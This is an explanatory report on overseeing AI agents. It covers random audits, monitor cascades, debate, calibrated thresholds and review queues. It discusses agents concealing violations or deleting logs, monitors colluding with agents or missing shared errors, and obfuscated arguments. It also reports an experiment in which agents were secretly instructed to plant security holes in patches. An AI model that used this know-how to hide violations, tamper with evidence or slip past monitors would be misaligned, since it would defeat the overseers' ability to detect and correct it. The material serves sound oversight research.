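Agarwal and colleagues also describe a cheaper arrangement, in which the auditor checks every answer and flags those it thinks are wrong. A judge, who may be a person or a debate, examines every flagged answer and a random share of the others. The system draws that share after the answer and the flag are final, and hides the draw from both the solver and the auditor. The judge therefore still sees some errors even if the auditor never flags anything. When the judge finds an unflagged error, the developer can penalise the solver for making it and the auditor for missing it.

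Random audits guarantee a minimum chance of exposure, but deterrence also requires a large enough penalty and a judge that, overall, fails bad answers more often than good ones after the auditor has chosen what to flag. Suppose the judge reviews every flagged answer and 1% of the rest, and fails 90% of the bad answers it reviews and 5% of the good ones. Suppose also that the solver always produces the kind of answer it aims for. If the auditor flags 60% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, a bad answer fails about 54% of the time and a good one about 0.3% of the time. The difference in payoff between passing and failing then needs to be only about 1.9 times the gain from misbehaving. If the auditor flags nothing, the failure rates drop to 0.9% and 0.05%, and the difference has to be about 118 times the gain.

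The auditor can make matters worse if the solver learns to write bad answers that look cleaner than good ones. The auditor may then flag mostly good answers, and as a result the judge may fail good answers more often than bad ones. A larger penalty would then push the solver further towards bad answers. Agarwal and colleagues warn that all of these rates can drift as the two AIs adapt to each other.

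Flagged answers are overrepresented among the judged answers, so the developer has to weight the results before estimating an overall failure rate. Suppose the auditor flags 2,000 of 100,000 answers and the judge finds 500 of these wrong. The judge also reviews a random 980 of the remaining 98,000 and finds 3 wrong. Dividing 503 errors by 2,980 judged answers gives an error rate of 17%. But each randomly reviewed answer represents 100 answers, so the right estimate is 500 + 3 × 100 = 800 errors, or 0.8%. Because the judge reviews so few of the unflagged answers, finding one more or one fewer error among them would change the estimate by 100 errors. The weighting corrects for how the system selected the answers, but not for the judge's mistakes.

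The judge's time is limited too. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to detect violations by firms, and finds that partial investment in monitoring can cause congestion instead of deterrence. The problem is worst when people must review the flagged cases and don't have time for all of them. A company whose reviewers are busy with flagged cases may be tempted to stop reviewing random ones, which are its only evidence of what the auditor misses.

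### Agents that hide the evidence

The models so far assume that the agent cannot affect the evidence, but an agent with access to its own logs could alter or delete them. Joshua Gans and Richard Holden study this possibility in a 2026 working paper, *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* Market Business News reports that in their model an agent can take an unauthorised action and try to make it harder to detect. Infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent in the model if evidence of the violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot learn before acting which actions the provider will audit, and the provider can set large enough penalties in the agent's objective.

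More frequent audits deter some agents, but those that still misbehave have more reason to hide their violations. For example, suppose an agent gains 1 from a violation, faces a penalty of 200 if caught, and can give up 0.3 to cut the chance that an audit exposes the violation from 100% to 20%.

- At an audit rate of 0.1%, the expected penalty is 0.2. Hiding would save 0.16 and cost 0.3, so the agent misbehaves openly.
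- At an audit rate of 1%, the expected penalty for misbehaving openly is 2, which is more than the gain. Hiding reduces it to 0.4. Adding the 0.3 spent on hiding, the total cost is 0.7, so the agent still misbehaves but now hides it.

Reviewers do ten times as much work at the higher rate, but the share of violations they catch only doubles, from 0.1% to 0.2%. A company that saw so few cases might conclude that its agents were behaving well. A larger penalty can still help. At 400, the agent's expected losses from misbehaving and hiding it total 1.1, which is enough to make it stop. But if the agent could destroy all the evidence for 0.3, no penalty would be large enough. The company would then have to keep the logs where its agents cannot change them, or reduce what an agent can gain.

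Gans and Holden also consider an agent with an impossible task that earns credit only for finishing. If an agent caught cheating loses only that credit, it may prefer cheating to stopping, which also earns nothing. Giving credit for stopping safely changes this. If finishing earns 1, stopping earns 0.5, and an agent caught cheating earns nothing, a 50% audit rate removes the advantage of cheating. At a 1% audit rate, stopping would have to earn 0.99, which leaves the agent almost no reason to attempt a difficult task that it could finish honestly. The company is better off combining a modest credit for stopping with a penalty for cheating beyond the lost reward.

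These are predictions from a model of incentives. Market Business News points out that the paper reports no new experiment and that its assumptions may not hold for every deployed agent.

### What counts as a penalty for a trained model

A fine deters a person who dislikes losing money and remembers the threat, but a language model has no money and may never learn what happened after an audit. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the question of what a model wants by defining it as having an incentive towards a behaviour only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. On this definition, a penalty is a low score that changes the model's weights during training.

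Deterrence in this sense doesn't depend on the model having information about the audit rate. Training averages over many attempts, so misbehaviour becomes less common if rare large penalties outweigh frequent small gains. This can work for behaviour that occurs often. In the running example, however, one action in 10,000 is harmful and reviewers see 1% of actions, so only one action in a million would be correctly penalised. If reviewers also wrongly fail one harmless action in 1,000, they would give about ten wrong penalties for each correct one, and the model would mostly learn to avoid whatever confuses reviewers.

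Developers can't make the penalty as large as they like either. They often clip or rescale rewards to keep training stable, because one very large value can disrupt what the model has already learned. If the gap between passing and failing can be at most ten times the gain from misbehaving, the audit rate has to be at least 10%, which means 2,083 reviewers instead of 208. Training also gives a violation that the audit misses the same reward as honest work.

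After release, a model's weights usually stay fixed, so a failed audit affects its later actions only if the developer retrains it, restricts its access or shuts it down. Audits still help estimate how often the model misbehaves and sometimes catch it, but they deter only a model that anticipates these consequences and acts to avoid them. Experiments are needed to determine whether current models do this.

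The audit rate that such a model expects matters more than the real one. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) analyses the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the Hugging Face platform, and treats the perceived risk of detection as a separate variable. It discusses honeytokens, which are false database entries that alert defenders when an intruder uses them, and quotes Gans, who thinks their "possible existence" will make agents more cautious. But the paper's model assumes that agents know the risk of detection exactly, so it doesn't cover an agent that is unsure whether any honeytokens exist.

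*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a developer who can neither punish a possibly misaligned AI nor restrict its options, but can test it in simulations that it can't distinguish from the real task. Committing to such tests lets the developer screen out a misaligned AI and discipline its behaviour, because the AI risks exposing itself whenever it misbehaves. The simulations must be convincing, and building them may cost as much as the reviews they replace.

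### Letting an opponent choose what to check

A reviewer who picks steps at random doesn't use any information about where an error is likely to be. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding the error, and would have to check 9,500 to have a 95% chance. If someone who knew where the error was pointed to it, the reviewer would have to check only that step.

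*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models this idea mathematically as a debate in which the opponent can point out a flaw and a verifier can ask for human judgements. It proves that, under suitable assumptions, the number of human judgements needed stays constant however long the reasoning is. For a contract of several thousand pages, people would have to judge only a small, fixed number of sentences.

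"Doubly efficient" means that both the verifier and the honest debater have a manageable amount of work. The original theory of debate allowed the debaters unlimited computation, so an honest debater might have needed an impossibly long time to win. In the new protocols, the honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone, and still wins with high probability against an opponent with unlimited computation. Human judgements are needed only in training. After release, the two models continue to debate, and the system accepts the answer if the opponent finds no flaw. The developer still pays to run both models, so the saving is in human labour.

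In pure mathematics, too, a few random checks can be enough to detect errors. The PCP theorem, a result about the difficulty of computation, provides a way to rewrite a solution so that a checker who reads only three random bits has a fixed chance of noticing that it is wrong. In effect, the rewriting spreads any error over much of the text. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem no longer holds when a computation relies on a black box, such as human judgement. Nobody knows how to rewrite a code change so that a security hole shows up throughout the text. They instead keep the number of checks small by making two models compete.

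The most serious objection to debate concerns obfuscated arguments. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes how a dishonest debater can construct an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to identify the wrong step. If the judge accepts every argument in which the opponent can't locate an error, dishonest debaters will win by making their arguments long and tangled, but if the judge rejects arguments because the opponent insists there must be an error somewhere, long arguments will lose even when they are sound. Random checks hardly help, because they are still unlikely to hit a single bad step among 10,000.

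The proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires that the models can write out their reasoning in a form that people could check completely, given enough time and care. An argument with too many branches to write out doesn't meet this requirement. A bug fix of a few hundred lines probably does, but a month of research by an AI agent probably doesn't, because it would involve thousands of judgements that the agent never recorded. *How to Avoid Debate* instead looks for protocols in which a single AI proves its answer to the verifier, without an opponent.

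## Theory: cheap monitors that pass doubtful cases upward

A cascade wastes much less effort than a random audit because it sends reviewers only suspicious cases. The version considered here has three stages: a cheap monitor that flags actions scoring above a threshold, a stronger model, and people. The monitor may be a list of forbidden commands, a small language model, or a probe (a very small classifier that reads the agent's internal activations).

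*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the design to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on detecting objects in images. In that work, a layer that needed little computation rejected the vast majority of candidates and left the heavier computation for the ambiguous ones. Shah and colleagues compare monitoring AI systems to computer security, where nearly all log entries record harmless behaviour and a few come from someone trying to avoid notice.

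### Why developers choose a weaker model

A weak monitor is easier to trust as well as cheaper. A monitor as capable as the agent could be misaligned and deliberately leave the agent's bad behaviour unflagged, which Shah and colleagues call collusion. Their simplest remedy is to use a monitor that isn't capable of colluding. Developers can check this by testing the model's situational awareness and strategic reasoning. They can also test a monitor they don't fully trust by slightly altering real transcripts to include known misbehaviour and checking whether the monitor flags it. A colluding monitor has to leave misbehaviour unflagged reliably, since flagging even half the cases would probably expose the agent.

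However, a model too weak to plan a deception may also be too weak to understand the agent's work. It could approve a code change whose edits to five files each look harmless but together open a security hole. Ideally it would recognise when it didn't understand the work and pass the case upward, but language models are unreliable at reporting their own uncertainty.

A monitor can miss a problem for reasons other than a lack of capability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models on finding a signal that a 20-line program could detect perfectly. They were right only 60.9% of the time on average. The more capable models did no better, although nine models are too few to rule out a modest link between capability and accuracy. Models that were told what to compare were right almost every time. A developer may therefore gain more from giving a cheap monitor precise instructions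 than from paying for a better one.

### What a cascade costs

If the monitor costs c₁ per action, the stronger model costs c₂, and the monitor passes on a share e of all actions, the average cost per action is

C = c₁ + e × c₂.

Suppose the monitor uses 0.1% as much computation as the agent and passes 5% of actions to a stronger model, which uses as much computation as the agent. The total is 0.1% + 5% × 100% = 5.1% of the agent's computation, compared with 100% for running the stronger model on every action. Reducing the monitor's computation to zero would only lower the total to 5%, while halving the share of actions it passes on would lower it to 2.6%.

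Most actions are harmless, so they largely determine the share of cases that a cheap monitor passes upward. *StepShield* (2026) used fixed rules to settle about three quarters of an agent's steps and a language model to check the rest, which cut the cost by 74.2%. When the rate of rogue behaviour rose from 1% to 20%, the share passed to the language model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%.

Developers can also pass on a fixed share of cases, choosing those with the highest scores, which is one of the options in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). This makes the cost predictable. But if a faulty update made 50,000 of the day's 1,000,000 actions harmful, a developer that always passed on 1% would examine only 10,000 actions.

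The formula leaves out human reviewers, whose time costs far more than running either model. Human review adds an average cost per action equal to the share of actions that reach a person multiplied by the cost of a careful review.

### Monitor and audit at the same human cost

Suppose the company's monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and that its flags go straight to people. It flags 90 of the day's 100 harmful actions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 10,089 in all. Fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the monitor could raise only one false alarm per 11,000 harmless actions. At 10 minutes each, reviewing the flags takes about 1,680 hours, roughly as long as a 1% random audit, but catches 90 harmful actions instead of an average of one.

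The advantage comes from the ratio of recall to false-positive rate, which here is 90 to 1. If the monitor flags some kind of harm at the same rate as harmless actions, the ratio for that harm is 1, and reviewers would do just as well picking cases at random.

A false-positive rate per action also understates how many sessions the monitor disturbs. If a session contains 100 actions and false alarms are independent, a 1% false-positive rate produces at least one false alarm in 63% of harmless sessions. That is tolerable if a flag sends one action to a reviewer, but not if it stops the agent. False alarms tend to cluster, which lowers the share of sessions affected a little. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a probe set to flag 5% of harmless calls flagged 59% of episodes, compared with the 69% expected if flags were independent. Shah and colleagues advise that even an extremely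 confident flag should usually lead to an audit, not a shutdown.

### Recall multiplies down the chain

Sending flagged actions to a stronger model first saves most of the reviewers' time. Suppose this model flags 90% of the harmful actions it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that if two checks err independently and both must flag an action, their recalls multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. Recall is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the false-positive rate is 0.05%. People review 581 actions, 81 of them harmful, which takes about 97 hours instead of 1,680.

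This adds nine missed actions a day. Another check with 90% recall would lower overall recall to 73%. Later checks never see what the monitor lets through, so Shah and colleagues suggest starting with a cheap monitor that has high recall and low precision, followed by checks with progressively higher precision. A developer can raise the monitor's recall by lowering its threshold. Suppose that this raises recall to 98% and the false-positive rate to 10%. People could not review the resulting 100,088 flags, but the stronger model would reduce them to 5,088.

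| Arrangement | Actions people review per day | Hours of review | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 1% | 10,000 | 1,667 | 1 |
| Monitor, then people | 10,089 | 1,682 | 90 |
| Monitor, then stronger model, then people | 581 | 97 | 81 |
| Monitor with lower threshold, then stronger model, then people | 5,088 | 848 | 88 |

The lower threshold catches seven more harmful actions for about 750 extra hours of review, or slightly over 100 hours each. It also requires running the stronger model on ten times as many actions. The company might use the lower threshold for payments and deletions and keep the higher one for everything else.

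*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) contrasts this arrangement, which it calls confirmation, with screening, where the second check examines whatever the first did not flag. Either check can raise the alarm in screening, so the second can catch what the first missed. But the company's stronger model would have to read 989,911 actions, 99% of the total, and would add about 49,500 false alarms. A developer can't claim both the low cost of confirmation and the high recall of screening, although the paper describes an earlier implementation that combined them this way.

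### Counting what the monitor misses

The ten harmful actions that the monitor misses each day probably have something in common, such as a kind of harm that was absent from the monitor's training data, and an agent could repeat that harm every day without being flagged. The company also can't use the flags to count the misses, because it sees 10,089 flags and 90 confirmed harmful actions whether the monitor missed ten others or a thousand.

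A small random audit of the unflagged actions can estimate how many harmful ones the monitor misses. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 unflagged actions a day, which takes 167 hours. If the monitor misses 1,000 harmful actions a day, the reviewers will find about one a day, or 30 in a month. If it misses ten a day, they will probably find none in a month. By the rule of three, 30,000 clean reviews mean that the monitor misses at most about 99 harmful actions a day, so its recall is at least 90 out of 189, or 48%. Confirming a recall of 90% would take hundreds of thousands of reviews. A small audit can therefore detect a monitor that has failed badly, but not one that is somewhat worse than its developers believe.

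### When checks make the same mistakes

The table's figure of 97 hours is correct only if the two models make independent errors. If the stronger model repeats the monitor's mistake on half of the false alarms, people have about 5,330 actions to review, which takes about 890 hours. *Agentic Security* concludes that two prompts to the same underlying model amount to a single detector with extra delay.

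Shared errors between the monitor and the agent are more dangerous. An agent that introduces a security hole by accident doesn't recognise it as one, and a monitor with similar training may not recognise it either. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. They started from an existing measure,

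k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, k is 0.5. Their own version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' confidence into account.

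Nine models then judged other models' answers to exam questions without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for how accurate those models were. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The study tested judgments of exam answers, not of harmful actions, but it is a reason to be wary of using a small model from the agent's own family as its monitor.

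Buying the monitor from another company may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. On one test, six leading models were equivalent to only 1.88 independent judges. Adding five open-weight models, whose errors overlapped less with those of the first six, raised this to 3.83. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to little more than two independent judges.

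Cheap judges of a different design can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested specialised scoring models and found that they made mistakes in the same places as general language models, so combining the two in a cascade gained little. A check that uses different evidence is more likely to be independent. For example, a fixed rule about which files an agent may change doesn't depend on any model's understanding of the code.

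### Agents that outgrow the monitor

A cheap monitor may become too easy to fool as agents become more capable. *Safety Cases* (2024) predicts that strongly superhuman systems will be difficult to monitor at all. Defenders of cascades reply that every safeguard fails at some level of capability, so critics need to explain how and when cascades would fail.

That is a fair reply, but the company might not notice the failure. If the monitor's recall fell from 90% to 30%, its daily flags would fall only from 10,089 to 10,029. Reviewers would confirm 30 harmful actions a day instead of 90, but that could just as easily mean the agents had improved. The monitor would miss 70 harmful actions a day, and reviewers who checked 1,000 random unflagged actions a day would find one about every two weeks. Planted test cases could reveal the drop sooner if they resemble what the new agents do. The company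 could then switch to a more capable monitor, but it would have less reason to trust that monitor not to collude.

### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

Conformal calibration is a method for choosing a monitor's threshold with a statistical guarantee. The developer runs the monitor on actions that people have already labelled harmful and sets the threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, explains that this can keep the probability of missing a harmful action below a chosen target, averaged over possible calibration samples and future actions. The method works with any monitor, but a poor monitor may meet the target only by blocking everything.

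It also needs enough harmful examples. With n of them, the target can't be below 1/(n + 1) unless the monitor blocks everything. If the company reviewed 50,000 random actions and found the expected five harmful ones, the lowest possible target would be 17%. A 5% target requires at least 19 examples. Ray tested 23 judges on a set with only 35 harmful examples, calibrating on half at a time. At a 5% target, every judge had to block everything. At 10%, a judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

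Long tasks need even more data. The simplest way to keep the risk for a 100-step task below 5% is to divide that target by 100 and allow a miss rate of 0.05% per step, which takes about 2,000 harmful examples. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids this division, but the developer then needs labelled tasks.

The guarantee holds only if future harmful actions are exchangeable with the calibration examples, which roughly means that both come from the same source in random order. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists ways this assumption can fail, such as an update to the agent or an adversary who chooses cases after seeing the calibration data. Blocking actions can also violate the assumption, because a blocked agent may try something else. Ray ran 389 tasks with and without a monitor that could block actions. In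 34 tasks an attack succeeded only without the monitor, but in five an attack succeeded only with it.

The method isn't guaranteed to warn users when exchangeability fails, although *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) found obvious symptoms after a severe change in the data. Some systems instead calibrate the false-positive rate, which guarantees nothing about recall. The false-positive rate can also exceed its target when the data changes. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), a classifier calibrated to flag 1% of legitimate emails flagged 2.1% of those from a different collection.

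### A threshold that adjusts itself

If conditions keep changing, a developer can adjust the system's caution as results come in. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) illustrates the need for this: a fixed threshold exceeded its risk target in 14 of 16 tests in which cases arrived in an unfavourable order. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that doesn't require exchangeability. It works as follows:

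- The agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score, U. One option is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.
- Several weaker overseers also score each action. The penalty, Δ, is the total difference between their scores for that action and their scores for the fallback.
- The system takes the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where λ controls how cautious it is.
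- It then observes the loss, ℓ, which in the simplest case is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not, and adds η(ℓ − α) to λ. Here α is the target rate of harm and η sets the size of the adjustment.

With a 5% target and η = 0.3, a harmful outcome raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. These changes cancel out when there is one harmful outcome for every 19 harmless ones, which is a harm rate of 5%. If harm is more common than that, λ rises until the system chooses the fallback more often.

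Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T,

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ̄ is the value at which the system always chooses the fallback. If λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 3 and η = 0.3, the extra term is 11/T, or 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and about 0.1 after 10,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations that the agent faces.

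They tested the method on 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench benchmark. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches per issue, and about half the time it had secret instructions to put a security hole in the most thorough one. They scored each patch with ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given four random files from the project. The quickest patch never contained a planted hole and served as the fallback.

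| Method | Patches deployed with a planted hole | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of harm stayed close to the target, but the overseers contributed little to that. Without overseers, a company could use the most thorough patch on a random 9% of issues and the fallback on the rest. It would deploy about 5% of patches with a hole and solve about 13.5% of issues, only two or three fewer out of 300 than the method solved at the same rate of harm. The guarantee limits how often harm occurs, and a system can meet it by giving up most of the agent's useful work.

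The method is more impressive in how it adapts. When the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80%, it kept the harm rate at 6.1%, against a target of 5%. A majority vote of the overseers, which also adjusted its threshold, let the rate rise to 18.2%.

The results were also better on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games in which players can gain by acting unethically. In one game, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% produced violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. At the 15% target, the agent scored about as well as without oversight. In a second game, a 10% target cut violations from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

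All of this depends on observing the losses. In the software test, the researchers knew which patches contained a planted hole. A company wouldn't know, and every harm it overlooked would lower λ as if the action had been safe. If it consistently noticed only one harmful outcome in ten, the true rate could settle at ten times the target, and this error would not average out over time. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the observed losses do average out, and that a delay of up to D actions adds only D/T to the bound.

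The fallback must also be harmless, and doing nothing isn't always safe. Shah and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car heading for a wall, where blocking the agent's action doesn't settle what the car should do instead. The overseers must score harmful actions differently from the fallback. If a harmful action and the fallback get the same scores, the penalty is zero and no value of λ will stop the action.

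Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a method for controlling a long-run average is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. In the running example, a target of one harmful action in 10,000 allows 100 a day, and one of those could delete the customer database.

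## Theory: what is lost when review comes after the action

A monitor that flags the deletion of a customer database does little good if a reviewer reads the flag half an hour later. The calculations so far included reviewers' hours but not the delay before each verdict. The company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, or about 700 a minute, so they take about 21,000 during a 30-minute delay, of which two are harmful on average.

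The number of actions at risk depends on how many agents the fault affects. At one action every five seconds, the fleet is equivalent to about 58 agents working around the clock. A single faulty agent takes 360 more actions before the verdict arrives, but if a faulty update has affected every agent, all 21,000 actions are suspect.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

Blocking review holds an action until someone approves it, while after-the-fact review examines the record once the action has been taken. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) calls periodic review of logs "asynchronous oversight" and notes that it also delays the power to correct the system. Reviewers can still stop the agent, repair the damage or have the model retrained, but they can't prevent the action. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026)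 mentions an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

Blocking prevents this but slows the agents. A session of 100 actions takes about 8 minutes without waits. If the monitor with a 1% false-positive rate sends its flags straight to people, and each flag holds the agent for 30 minutes, the average session has one wait and takes 38 minutes. If a stronger model filters the flags first, only 581 of the day's actions reach a person, and the average wait per session falls to under 2 minutes.

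Many companies could tolerate some delay. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 66% of surveyed deployments allowed response times of minutes or longer, and only 5 of 20 interview case studies needed real-time responses. Many of the agents did background work, such as preparing requests for insurance approval. But a user who accepts a few minutes for a whole task may not accept a 30-minute pause in the middle of it.

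### Why queues lengthen near capacity

The result of a ten-minute review can easily take far longer than ten minutes to arrive, because cases wait behind one another. Suppose a small specialist team handles one case at a time and can do ten reviews an hour, an average of 0.1 hours each. Cases arrive at random, and review times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution.

Let L be the average number of cases waiting or under review, and T the average time from a case's arrival to its verdict. A new case finds L cases ahead of it on average, and then needs its own review:

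T = 0.1 × (L + 1).

L also equals the arrival rate, λ, multiplied by the time each case stays. If nine cases arrive every hour and each stays for an hour, nine are present on average. Substituting L = λT gives

T = 1 / (10 − λ).

| Arrivals per hour | Share of capacity used | Average cases present | Average time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 30 minutes |
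| 9 | 90% | 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 99% | 99 | 10 hours |

Going from 9 to 9.9 arrivals an hour adds 10% to the workload but makes the delay ten times as long, because the team needs spare capacity to clear a backlog. It can work off ten extra cases in about 10 hours at 9 arrivals an hour, but needs about 100 hours at 9.9. At 10 or more, the queue grows without limit.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula, in which the wait before work begins also depends on how much the time per case varies. If every review took exactly six minutes, that wait would be half as long. AI assistance can therefore reduce the average time per case and still lengthen the queue. In one of the paper's examples, AI reduces the human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but errors that escape review occasionally cause long repairs. By the formula, when tasks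 arrive at 50% of the unaided team's capacity, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42. At 90% of that capacity, the time saved matters more, and the wait falls from about five hours to three.

Large teams that share one queue do much better. If the company had 220 reviewers, with about 73 on duty at any time, they could handle the monitor's 10,089 flags a day with an average wait of about two minutes. With only 208 reviewers, enough for a 1% random audit, the company could do 9,984 reviews a day, so the backlog would grow by 105 cases a day. After a month, a new flag would wait more than seven hours. A company can set its audit rate to suit its staff, but the number of flags depends on what the agents do and where the monitor's threshold is set.

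The two-minute figure also depends on flags arriving independently. If a faulty update produced 5,000 extra flags, the 220 reviewers would need about 11 days to catch up.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, lists the options for a company whose reviewers have as many flagged cases as they can handle: hire more reviewers, send them fewer cases, or refuse actions automatically. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests capping each reviewer's load and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when the load exceeds the cap. The agents then work only as fast as people can review them, so the company loses some of the speed that made them attractive.

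Without such a rule, reviewers may save time by checking less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats human attention as a limited resource that every request for approval uses up. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate that a reviewer who weighs the costs will skip any case whose chance of containing an error is below

π* = θ / (κK),

where θ is the cost of keeping other cases waiting, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss from an error that escapes. In their numerical example, a larger share of risky work raises this threshold from 11% to 33%. A case with a one-in-four chance of an error, which the reviewer would once have checked, now goes through unexamined.

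### Which savings shorten the delay

A learned overseer shortens the delay most, because it can judge an action before the agent's next step. This makes it practical for the company to block every action until the overseer approves it. But careful reviews are still slow, and they determine how soon the overseer can be trained to detect a new kind of harm. If collecting reviews and retraining takes a week, agents take 7,000,000 actions under an overseer that may not detect the harm.

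A cheap monitor also scores actions quickly, so the company can hold a suspicious action at once, but the case still has to wait in a queue for a final verdict. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose monitor flags a possible compliance violation while an agent is signing up a client. Someone with expertise then has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement. A cascade shortens the wait by sending fewer cases to people, but harmful actions that the monitor misses go ahead without delay.

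Random audits reduce the workload, and lowering the audit rate may shorten the queue, but reviewing a selected action still takes ten minutes. Blocking the selected actions until they are reviewed would stop few harmful ones, because a 1% audit selects only about 1% of them. Random audits are therefore suitable only where late correction is good enough.

### When late feedback is enough

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain the system. Developers then don't have to anticipate every difficult case, because they can train the system on the decisions it actually faces and correct its errors before they add up to serious harm. They can use a random sample of those decisions if it is large enough to train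 on, since only the average matters.

Suppose reviewers audit 1% of the company's actions, developers need 30 examples of a fault before they can train it away, and retraining takes another week. If the fault causes 100 harmful actions a day, the reviewers find about one example a day. The fault therefore lasts about 37 days and causes about 3,700 harmful actions. The situation is low-stakes only if the company can absorb all of them.

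Christiano also gives a formal version. Over T decisions, the system should lose no more than the order of

ρk√T

compared with an aligned system. Here ρ is the most that one decision can cost, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before training catches up with the data. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision eventually becomes small.

For the company, "eventually" could be a long time. The formula leaves out a constant factor. If that factor is 1 and the delay is 21,000 actions, the bound is no better than assuming the worst about every decision until the agents have taken 441 million actions. That takes about 15 months. If the company retrains once a day, the delay k is 1,000,000 actions, and reaching the same point takes about 2,700 years. Actual losses could be far below the bound. Christiano can't prove the bound for neural networks, although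 he expects something similar to hold. The practical case for late feedback therefore depends on how quickly retraining works, which developers have to measure.

An agent that answers routine customer questions probably meets the assumption, because the company can apologise for 3,700 clumsy replies. A coding agent whose changes stay in a test copy until release probably meets it too. An agent that can delete the only copy of a database doesn't, because a single decision can do too much damage. An agent that can quickly alter its own training data doesn't either, because it could disable the process meant to correct it.

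Late feedback can also fail when every step is small. An agent might give itself one unnecessary permission each day. Reviewers could revoke any of these permissions, but if they miss the pattern and approve each one, training will reinforce the habit. Christiano's assumption allows feedback to be late but still requires it to be right. He warns that even without any high-stakes decisions, a situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand.

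### Saving slow approval for irreversible actions

A company could require approval only for irreversible actions, since those can't be corrected later. If one action in 1,000 is irreversible, reviewing those actions carefully takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 reviewers. *Magentic-UI* (2025), an agent system that works alongside its user, takes this approach. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before uploading a file but scrolls a page without asking. Clicking a button is a "maybe", so a language model decides whether the user needs to approve it.

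A click may open a menu or confirm a purchase, and the consequences of an action are often harder to see than in these examples. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent responsible already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup can therefore restore a deleted document but can't make a published one secret again.

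Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools for agents into five classes of reversibility. They could compare 481 of these labels with ones derived from the tools' own technical descriptions, and 118 differed. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with the original label on only 75. Most of the ratings that differed were stricter than the original. Ratings by one AI-assisted author can't establish which labels are correct, but the disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who might have seen a change or who could reverse it. A company would have to settle these questions for its own systems.

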